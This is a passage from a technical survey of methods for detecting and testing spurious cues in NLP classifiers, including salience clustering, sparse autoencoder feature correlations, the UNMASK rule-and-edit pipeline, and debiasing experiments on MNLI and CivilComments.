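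Among Wikipedia comments, the method found a group in which every comment began with "redirect talk:". These automatic messages are always harmless and make up more than 1% of the test set. A model can classify them without learning anything about toxicity, which slightly inflates its test accuracy. The messages did not form a group in the [CLS] vectors.

Salience also improved the search for neighbours. Ebert and colleagues sampled 200 misclassified Wikipedia comments and picked out 28 whose predictions they could not understand from the text. They looked for an explanation in the five nearest training comments with the predicted label. They found one for 22 of the 28 with salience and for only 6 with the [CLS] vectors that Rajani and colleagues had used for NLI. For example, BERT classified "fine with me . ck" as toxic, and the neighbours contained swear words that commenters had split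 with punctuation, leaving "ck" as a separate token. A simpler method, which weighted words by their statistical association with the predicted label, explained 20 cases. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may not be meaningful, because deciding what counts as an explanation is subjective.

Ebert and colleagues note that the method cannot find cues that depend on word order, length or position, or on only one sentence of a pair. It also cannot represent how many words two sentences share. For cues that consist of specific words, however, it has the strongest evidence of the methods in this section, because it found a real cue that clustering [CLS] vectors missed.

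A person still has to decide whether a group's important words are spurious. "3 out of 10" expresses the reviewer's opinion, so using it isn't wrong in the way that using a director's name is. Relying on the rating becomes a problem if the classifier has to work on reviews without ratings, or if it ignores the rest of a review whenever the review contains a number. Ebert and colleagues also inserted the most salient words from toxic comments into harmless ones, which raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 41 points on average. Whether that increase is a fault depends on the word, since some insults should raise the probability.

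### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) splits a hidden vector into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It computes the features as

*a* = σ(*W*x + *b*),

where x is the hidden vector and σ is a function that sets many of the results to zero. A second set of weights reconstructs x from *a*. Training minimises the reconstruction error and penalises active features, so each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs. A language model then labels each feature after seeing ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't.

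Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used such features to search datasets for unexpected correlations. They gave each text to Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 61,500 labelled features were active anywhere in the text. For every pair of features *i* and *j*, they divided the pointwise mutual information, which Gururangan and colleagues had used for words and labels, by −log P(*i*, *j*). This score, called NPMI, is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they only occur together. If two features are each active in 10 of 1,000 texts and occur together in 8, the NPMI is log 80 / log 125, or 0.91. Jiang and colleagues kept only pairs whose labels had dissimilar meanings, to skip obvious ones such as "dog" and "pet".

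As a test, the researchers planted unusual combinations in 10 of 1,000 texts: Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The SAE features recovered all of them. A language model that read the same texts and listed correlations found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when they shuffled the texts.

In 5,000 comments from CivilComments, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. This link between toxicity and identity groups was already known, and the method found it without anyone naming a group beforehand.

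SAE features can also make clustering more selective. Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 solutions to maths problems using only the features whose labels were close to "step by step reasoning". The clusters differed in how the solutions were written, such as whether they used words like "first" and "then", while clusters of ordinary text vectors differed mainly in the topic of the problem. Someone looking for annotation artifacts could use the same method to group hypotheses by style instead of content.

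With 61,500 features there are almost 1.9 billion pairs, and two features that occur only once each, in the same text, also have an NPMI of 1. The user has to check how many texts contain both features and whether their labels are accurate, then work out what broader pattern connects them. Jiang and colleagues add that the search can only find what the SAE has learned to represent. They did not test the method on relations between two sentences, such as word overlap.

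The features come from the model that reads the texts, not from the classifier under investigation, so they reveal correlations in the data and not shortcuts. In one case, Jiang and colleagues also tested a trained model. In a sample of 10,000 training examples for the language model Tulu 3, maths features in the prompts were linked to a "hope" feature in the responses, because many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then gave Tulu 3 new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase. Tulu 3 used it most often for problems that had several parts and involved a character, including some programming problems. A related model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, never used the phrase.

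## Testing whether the model relies on a suspected shortcut

A cluster with an unusual mix of labels or a high error rate suggests that its examples share a cue, but they may instead share a source or a topic. When Jiang and colleagues searched the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, they found that question-and-answer formats tended to occur with software, and biographies with lists of categories. Both links were real, but they arose because much of the Pile comes from StackExchange, a question-and-answer website, and from Wikipedia. A shared topic is less likely to produce such a cluster in MNLI, where workers wrote a hypothesis for every label from the same premise, than in online comments, where some topics attract more abuse than others.

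Wrong labels can also make some examples in a cluster look like exceptions to a pattern. Or the shared feature may be real evidence for the label, like the word "excellent" in a positive film review.

To test whether a cluster reveals a shortcut, a researcher must identify the feature its texts share and measure how strongly that feature is associated with the label in data not used to form the cluster. The researcher must then remove the feature from some texts without changing their correct labels and check whether the model's predictions change.

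### Naming what the examples share

A useful description of a cluster fits most of its texts and few others. *SEAL* (2022) used language models to describe clusters of classifier errors, and *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) added a test of those descriptions. *DISCERN* clustered validation texts using vectors from a general-purpose model rather than from the classifier, then picked the clusters with above-average error rates. GPT-3.5 wrote a description of each cluster, and another language model, Mixtral, checked which texts it fitted. GPT-3.5 then revised the description, up to five times, until it fitted more than 80% of the texts in the cluster and less than 20% of those outside.

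Menon and Srivastava used the descriptions to generate 1,000 extra training examples for a classifier of news topics. Its accuracy was 83.4% with the revised descriptions, 81.0% with the first drafts, and 80.7% when the language model imitated examples from the cluster without a description. The differences were only about one point on two other datasets. People were also 25% better at recognising new examples of a weakness when given a description instead of a sample from the cluster.

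A description can fit a cluster well and still miss the reason for the errors. Several news stories in one of the clusters were about courts and regulators dealing with internet services, but knowing this topic doesn't reveal which features misled the classifier. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of how people interpret groups of images, therefore measured how many images in a group match a person's description separately from whether the model really does worse on images of that kind. The researchers expected that the number of matching images would not predict whether the model did worse.

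### From a correlation to an edit

The link between a suspected cue and a label has to hold in data other than the examples that suggested it. If someone picks the most striking word from a cluster of contradictions, that word will be associated with contradiction in that cluster, whether or not it is elsewhere.

The next check is to test the model on examples that contain the cue but have a different label from the one the cue suggests. For example, the BERT model of Liu and colleagues did worse on neutral MNLI pairs with negation than on those without, as if it treated negation as a sign of contradiction. But pairs with negation may also be harder for other reasons. Comparing the model's predictions on a text and a counterfactual edit of it can rule out many of these.

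Removing the cue tests whether the prediction depends on it, while keeping the cue and changing the rest of the text tests whether the cue is enough to produce the prediction. *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach. It collects word sequences that are frequent in the training data and associated with one of the model's predictions, then inserts each sequence into texts on which the classifier is uncertain. A sequence passes if the predicted label then gets an average probability above 70%. On SST-2, 17 of 67 sequences passed, compared with 154 of 228 on a set of longer film reviews. In the longer reviews, "because he's" was enough to make BERT predict a negative review. The altered texts are often ungrammatical, which may partly explain the model's predictions.

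To check whether the method finds known shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues planted odd phrases such as "ike hurricane october precipitation" in the training data. The method found the planted phrases on three of four datasets, but not on SST-2, when 80% of the examples contained such a phrase and 90% of those had the same label, though few real cues are that common.

They also asked four machine learning developers which of the sequences found in the original data were bad reasons for a prediction. The developers agreed completely on a reading comprehension dataset. For one model trained on SST-2, they agreed no more than expected by chance, mainly because of very short sequences such as "n't" as a sign of a negative review. People may therefore disagree about whether a model should use a cue even after an edit shows that it does.

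### UNMASK: rules instead of clusters

Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, automates these steps but gets its suspected shortcuts from a language model instead of from clusters. GPT-4o reads unlabelled training examples in batches of 40 and suggests surface patterns that recur in them. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. One such line checks whether two sentences share more than half their words. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, reviews the code for mistakes.

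GPT-4o suggested 625 rules from 5,000 MNLI pairs, and 172 remained after duplicates and faulty rules were removed. UNMASK tests each rule with each of the three labels. Because this involves many tests, it limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. It also requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and repeats the test on the 30% of examples it set aside. It then ranks the surviving rules by how strong, common and precise they are, and keeps ten.

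For each of the ten cues, GPT-4o edits examples that contain the cue and have the label that usually goes with it. The code checks that the cue is gone. Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without seeing the original label, and if the two labels differ, GPT-4o tries again. The effect on the classifier is

Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited text) − *p*(label | original text).

If the model gave a pair an 85% probability of entailment before the edit and 70% after it, Δ*p* is −15 points. UNMASK counts a cue as confirmed if the average drop exceeds 3 points and a drop that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The table shows the average change for BERT, in percentage points, for each of the ten MNLI cues.

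| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Change | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| More than half the words shared (of the shorter sentence) | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| More than 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
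| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| "All", "never" or similar in both sentences, but negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Is", "there" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
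| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

UNMASK confirmed nine cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the same ones in all three training runs of each model. It found word overlap and negation without anyone naming them, which is good evidence that the search works. The ten cues represent fewer than ten separate shortcuts, because three are versions of word overlap and six involve negation or words like "always". The remaining cue is length. When a text contains several of the cues, GPT-4o removes them together, so each figure is an upper limit on what one cue contributes.

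The test of the cue in the last row used only 27 edited examples. If the true effect were the size observed for BERT, a test with that few examples would give a significant result about a third of the time at a 5% threshold and about 15% of the time at the 1% threshold that UNMASK uses. A larger sample might confirm that the model relies on the cue.

### What the edits may have changed besides the cue

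A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from CivilComments. The cue was gone in 98, and the correct label was unchanged in 94. Five of the six changed labels were in MNLI, typically because the edit weakened a statement, for example from "never" to "rarely". The edited examples originally had the label whose probability UNMASK tracks, so changing the correct label can lower that probability even if the model uses no shortcut. For example, if 10% of the edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the model correctly lowered the probability of contradiction by 70 points on those, the average would fall by 7 points. The actual changes in meaning were mostly slight, so they probably lowered the average by much less.

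An edit can also make a pair harder without changing its label. Rewriting an entailed hypothesis in other words lowers the overlap, but it also requires the model to recognise the new words as equivalent, so even a model without an overlap shortcut could become less certain. This may explain part of the fall of 11 to 15 points for overlap. A good control would rewrite the same hypotheses equally heavily while keeping the overlap high, but Ravuru and Srivastava do not report one. For the three contradiction cues confirmed only for BERT, RoBERTa is a partial control, because it received the same edited texts and its predictions barely changed.

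Some edits may leave the suspected shortcut in place. In one MNLI pair, the premise describes pagoda-shaped temples in Nepal, and the hypothesis denies that temples there may have this form, on the grounds that "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed the hypothesis to say that temples "cannot" have the form because the style is "unknown". UNMASK's list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the code counts the negation as removed. If a model relies on negation in general, the test would underestimate this reliance because the edited hypothesis still contains a negation.

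### Film reviews and online comments

The same procedure gave the desired result on film reviews. The statistical filter selected 20 cues from SST-2 and IMDB, nearly all of them words of praise or criticism. Thirteen occurred often enough for an edit test, and none passed. The average change was 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB, though Ravuru and Srivastava tested only one BERT model per dataset.

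They conclude at one point that the models have learned to ignore these words, but the test cannot show that. The edited review must still be positive, so if GPT-4o deletes "excellent", the praise must remain in some other form. A model that relies heavily on words of praise would therefore still predict "positive". The result shows only that the prediction does not depend on these particular words.

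The CivilComments results show that a cue can pass the test without being spurious. All ten cues passed for both BERT and RoBERTa when GPT-4o removed co-occurring cues together. Removing mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 points, and removing frequent uses of "you" lowered it by 40. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered it the most, by 67 points. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so a classifier should use them. A person has to remove such cues from the list before anyone trains a model to ignore the listed cues.

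In a stricter version of the test, GPT-4o removed one cue and left the others in place. For BERT, nine of the ten cues still passed, and only interjections failed.

### Cues in preference data

Developers of language models often train a *reward model* to predict which of several responses people prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first half of UNMASK on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses. The table shows some of the cues they found.

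| Part of the benchmark | Cue in the response | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
| Safety | An apology | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred | 2.83 |

A reward model could score well on the maths problems partly by recognising a polite opening phrase. Ravuru and Srivastava tested no reward model on these cues, so it is unknown whether any does this. Some of the correlations may also be legitimate, because a refusal can be the better answer when a prompt asks for someone's personal information, and refusals often contain apologies. In the part that tests whether responses follow exact instructions, none of 95 candidate cues passed the filter.

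Jiang and colleagues tested Tulu 3 after finding a correlation in its training data involving the phrase "I hope it is correct". They traced the phrase to a formatting instruction that Tulu 3's developers had given the model that wrote the training examples. When Jiang and colleagues asked a language model to list correlations in the same data, it did not list this one.

### Does acting on a confirmed cue help?

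Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed cues to retrain the classifiers in several ways. One was product-of-experts training, which combines the main model with one that sees only the cues (∝ means "proportional to"):

*p*(label) ∝ *p*_cue(label) × *p*_main(label).

Suppose the cue model gives a high-overlap pair an 80% probability of entailment, and the main model gives entailment and non-entailment 50% each. The combined probability of entailment is then also 80%. If the pair is an entailment, the loss is already low, so training changes the main model little. If it isn't, the correct label gets only 20%, and the main model must give that label 80% to bring the combined probability up to 50%. The main model therefore learns mostly from the minority examples. After training, it makes predictions without the cue model.

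*Last-layer retraining* retrains only the classifier head on balanced data, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. For each cue, UNMASK's code groups the training examples by label and by whether they contain the cue, then draws the same number from each group. Earlier work on this method needed people to label the groups.

The table shows BERT's results in percent, averaged over three training runs. Examples are grouped by label and whether negation is present for MNLI, and by label and the identity group mentioned for CivilComments.

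| Training | HANS | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 71.3 | 66.0 |
| Product of experts, with weights that balance cues and labels | 65.0 | 73.2 | 64.7 |
| Last layer only, on balanced groups | – | 37.9 | 71.8 |
| Whole model, on balanced groups | 56.8 | 68.6 | 67.0 |

On HANS, the weighted version of product-of-experts gained 12.6 points. On CivilComments, last-layer retraining gained 12.9 points and slightly exceeded a published result of 70.1% for groups labelled by hand, but on MNLI it badly hurt performance on the worst group. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a single layer can separate comments about identity groups from toxic ones, but cannot correct cues that involve three labels and the relation between two sentences. Anyone repairing a classifier therefore has to try several methods,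 even with a confirmed list of cues.

Lower sensitivity to a cue does not guarantee a better classifier either. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the edit test on retrained BERT models, last-layer retraining reduced the average shift by 62%, compared with 52% for product-of-experts. Yet last-layer retraining performed far worse than product-of-experts on MNLI.

With last-layer retraining on CivilComments, UNMASK's cues gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%. The ten words most strongly associated with a label gave 64.8%, a word list that had passed UNMASK's statistical filter gave 68.2%, and unfiltered suggestions from a language model gave 65.1%. With product-of-experts training, however, the simple word list did better than UNMASK's cues, with 69.3% against 66.0%.

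The results for individual groups help explain the reversal. Compared with the average of the simpler lists, product-of-experts training with UNMASK's cues was up to 6.1 points more accurate on harmless comments and up to 5.9 points less accurate on toxic ones, with the same pattern in all eight identity groups. The simple list contained only insults, while most of UNMASK's cues were identity terms. A model trained to rely less on those terms wrongly flags fewer harmless comments but misses more toxic ones. Which error is worse depends on how a website uses the classifier and can't be determined from worst-group accuracy.

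There is less evidence that the edit test improves the result. On CivilComments, last-layer retraining of BERT reached 71.8% with the nine cues that passed the stricter test and 70.7% with all ten. The standard deviations between runs were 1.9 and 2.8 points, so the difference may be chance. The test is more useful for deciding when not to debias a model. When Ravuru and Srivastava debiased the IMDB classifier against word groups that had failed the test, last-layer retraining barely changed its accuracy on IMDB (91.9%, down from 92.1%) and lowered it on a set of tweets from 79.0% to 75.3%.

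### When debiasing moves a model to another cue

A debiased model may switch to a cue that nobody has noticed. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei studied this in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (2023) by building six small tasks with two planted cues each. They debiased BERT against one cue and treated the other as unknown.

In one task, the model had to tell whether two nearly identical sentences differed by a synonym or an antonym, as in "What the group hate most is the sickness" and the same sentence with "illness". In the known cue, the verb changed from "hate" to "like" for synonyms and to "love" for antonyms. The hidden cue was an opening phrase, such as "What we think", that was the same in both sentences for synonyms and different for antonyms. The two cues were independent.

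The table shows how often the model's prediction matched the label associated with each cue, before and after product-of-experts training. A model that doesn't use a cue would match its label 50% of the time. The last column gives accuracy on examples without either cue.

| Task | Known cue | Hidden cue | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and antonyms | 90 → 50 | 75 → 100 | 68 → 70 |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 85 → 50 | 64 → 75 | 100 → 94 |
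| Common sense | 92 → 48 | 73 → 100 | 50 → 51 |
| Finding the greater number | 99 → 50 | 53 → 60 | 95 → 94 |
| Comparing sums | 98 → 50 | 61 → 63 | 83 → 81 |
| Divisibility | 98 → 50 | 69 → 99 | 50 → 50 |

Debiasing almost eliminated the model's reliance on the known cue, so a challenge set for that cue would have indicated complete success. But reliance on the hidden cue increased in every task, and it increased most where the task was hardest for BERT. A method that gives less weight to examples with the known cue had the same effect. A third method, *confidence regularisation*, trains the model to be less certain on biased examples. It slightly reduced reliance on the hidden cue in three of the six tasks, but it was less effective at removing reliance on the known cue and never improved accuracy by more than a fraction of a point.

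Ravichander and colleagues also repeated the experiment without a hidden cue. BERT still scored no higher than about 53% on common sense and 50% on divisibility. Removing a shortcut doesn't help if the model can't learn the task from the available examples.

These datasets are artificial, and each hidden cue was a simple alternative to the known one. Real data may contain no such alternative, or dozens of weaker ones. BERT's gains on HANS suggest that debiasing against UNMASK's cues taught it something about sentence structure, or at least made it answer "entailment" less automatically. Still, anyone who debiases a model should then repeat the whole search for cues, not just the test for the cue they removed. The search should include an edit test, because debiasing can make a cue easier to find in a model's vectors even as the model relies on it less.

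### What rules miss and what clusters miss

UNMASK can only find cues that can be written as a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic, style and differences in meaning among the cues it cannot detect. Clusters of hidden vectors may reflect all of these, but clustering doesn't identify which cue a cluster reflects. Clusters also tend to miss rare cues. A pattern that occurs in 1% of contradictions will hardly affect a cluster of thousands of pairs, but a rule can pick out every case.

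Rules can be derived from a model's errors instead of from labels, which makes the approach more like clustering. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (2023) looks for combinations of words that are more common in misclassified texts than in correctly classified ones. For example, if "how" and "many" occur together mainly in misclassified questions, the model may have trouble with counting. The patterns can include sets of interchangeable words, such as synonyms, but they still consist of words.

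To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would plant the same cues in a text dataset and count how many each approach finds. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares several methods for finding weak subgroups, including k-means and GEORGE, using a measure that would suit this test. For each group a method finds, the measure takes the ten examples that most clearly belong to it and calculates what share come from a given planted group. The planted group's score is the highest such share across the groups found.

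*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) compared language models with standard clustering methods at sorting text generators' errors into types. On artificial errors with known types, Gemini's groups agreed with the true ones at 0.70 to 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.44 for k-means and 0.49 for bottom-up clustering. On real errors, agreement was low for every method, at most 0.17 for the language models and 0.05 for clustering.

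*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) traced an image classifier's errors to a cue planted in its training data. It grouped test images by which training examples had influenced the model's predictions for them, then took the group with the lowest accuracy and found the 50 training images that had most harmed predictions for that group. About 80% of those images contained the cue. Finding the most harmful training examples could also help with text, because it shows people which part of the training data to inspect.

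Of the text methods, DISCERN comes closest to combining clusters with named features, but it doesn't use the classifier's own vectors or test its descriptions by editing the text. No published study appears to turn clusters of a text classifier's vectors into rules and verify those rules, or to compare clusters and rules on the same planted cues in text.

Combining them would require few changes. UNMASK currently shows GPT-4o ordinary batches of 40 training examples, and it could show 40 from a single cluster instead. If code can't express what those examples share, a language model could check whether an edit has removed it. When Ravuru and Srivastava tried this with patterns that code can also check, Qwen3-32B's answers matched the code's 94% of the time, but only 85% when a pattern combined two conditions or included a negation.
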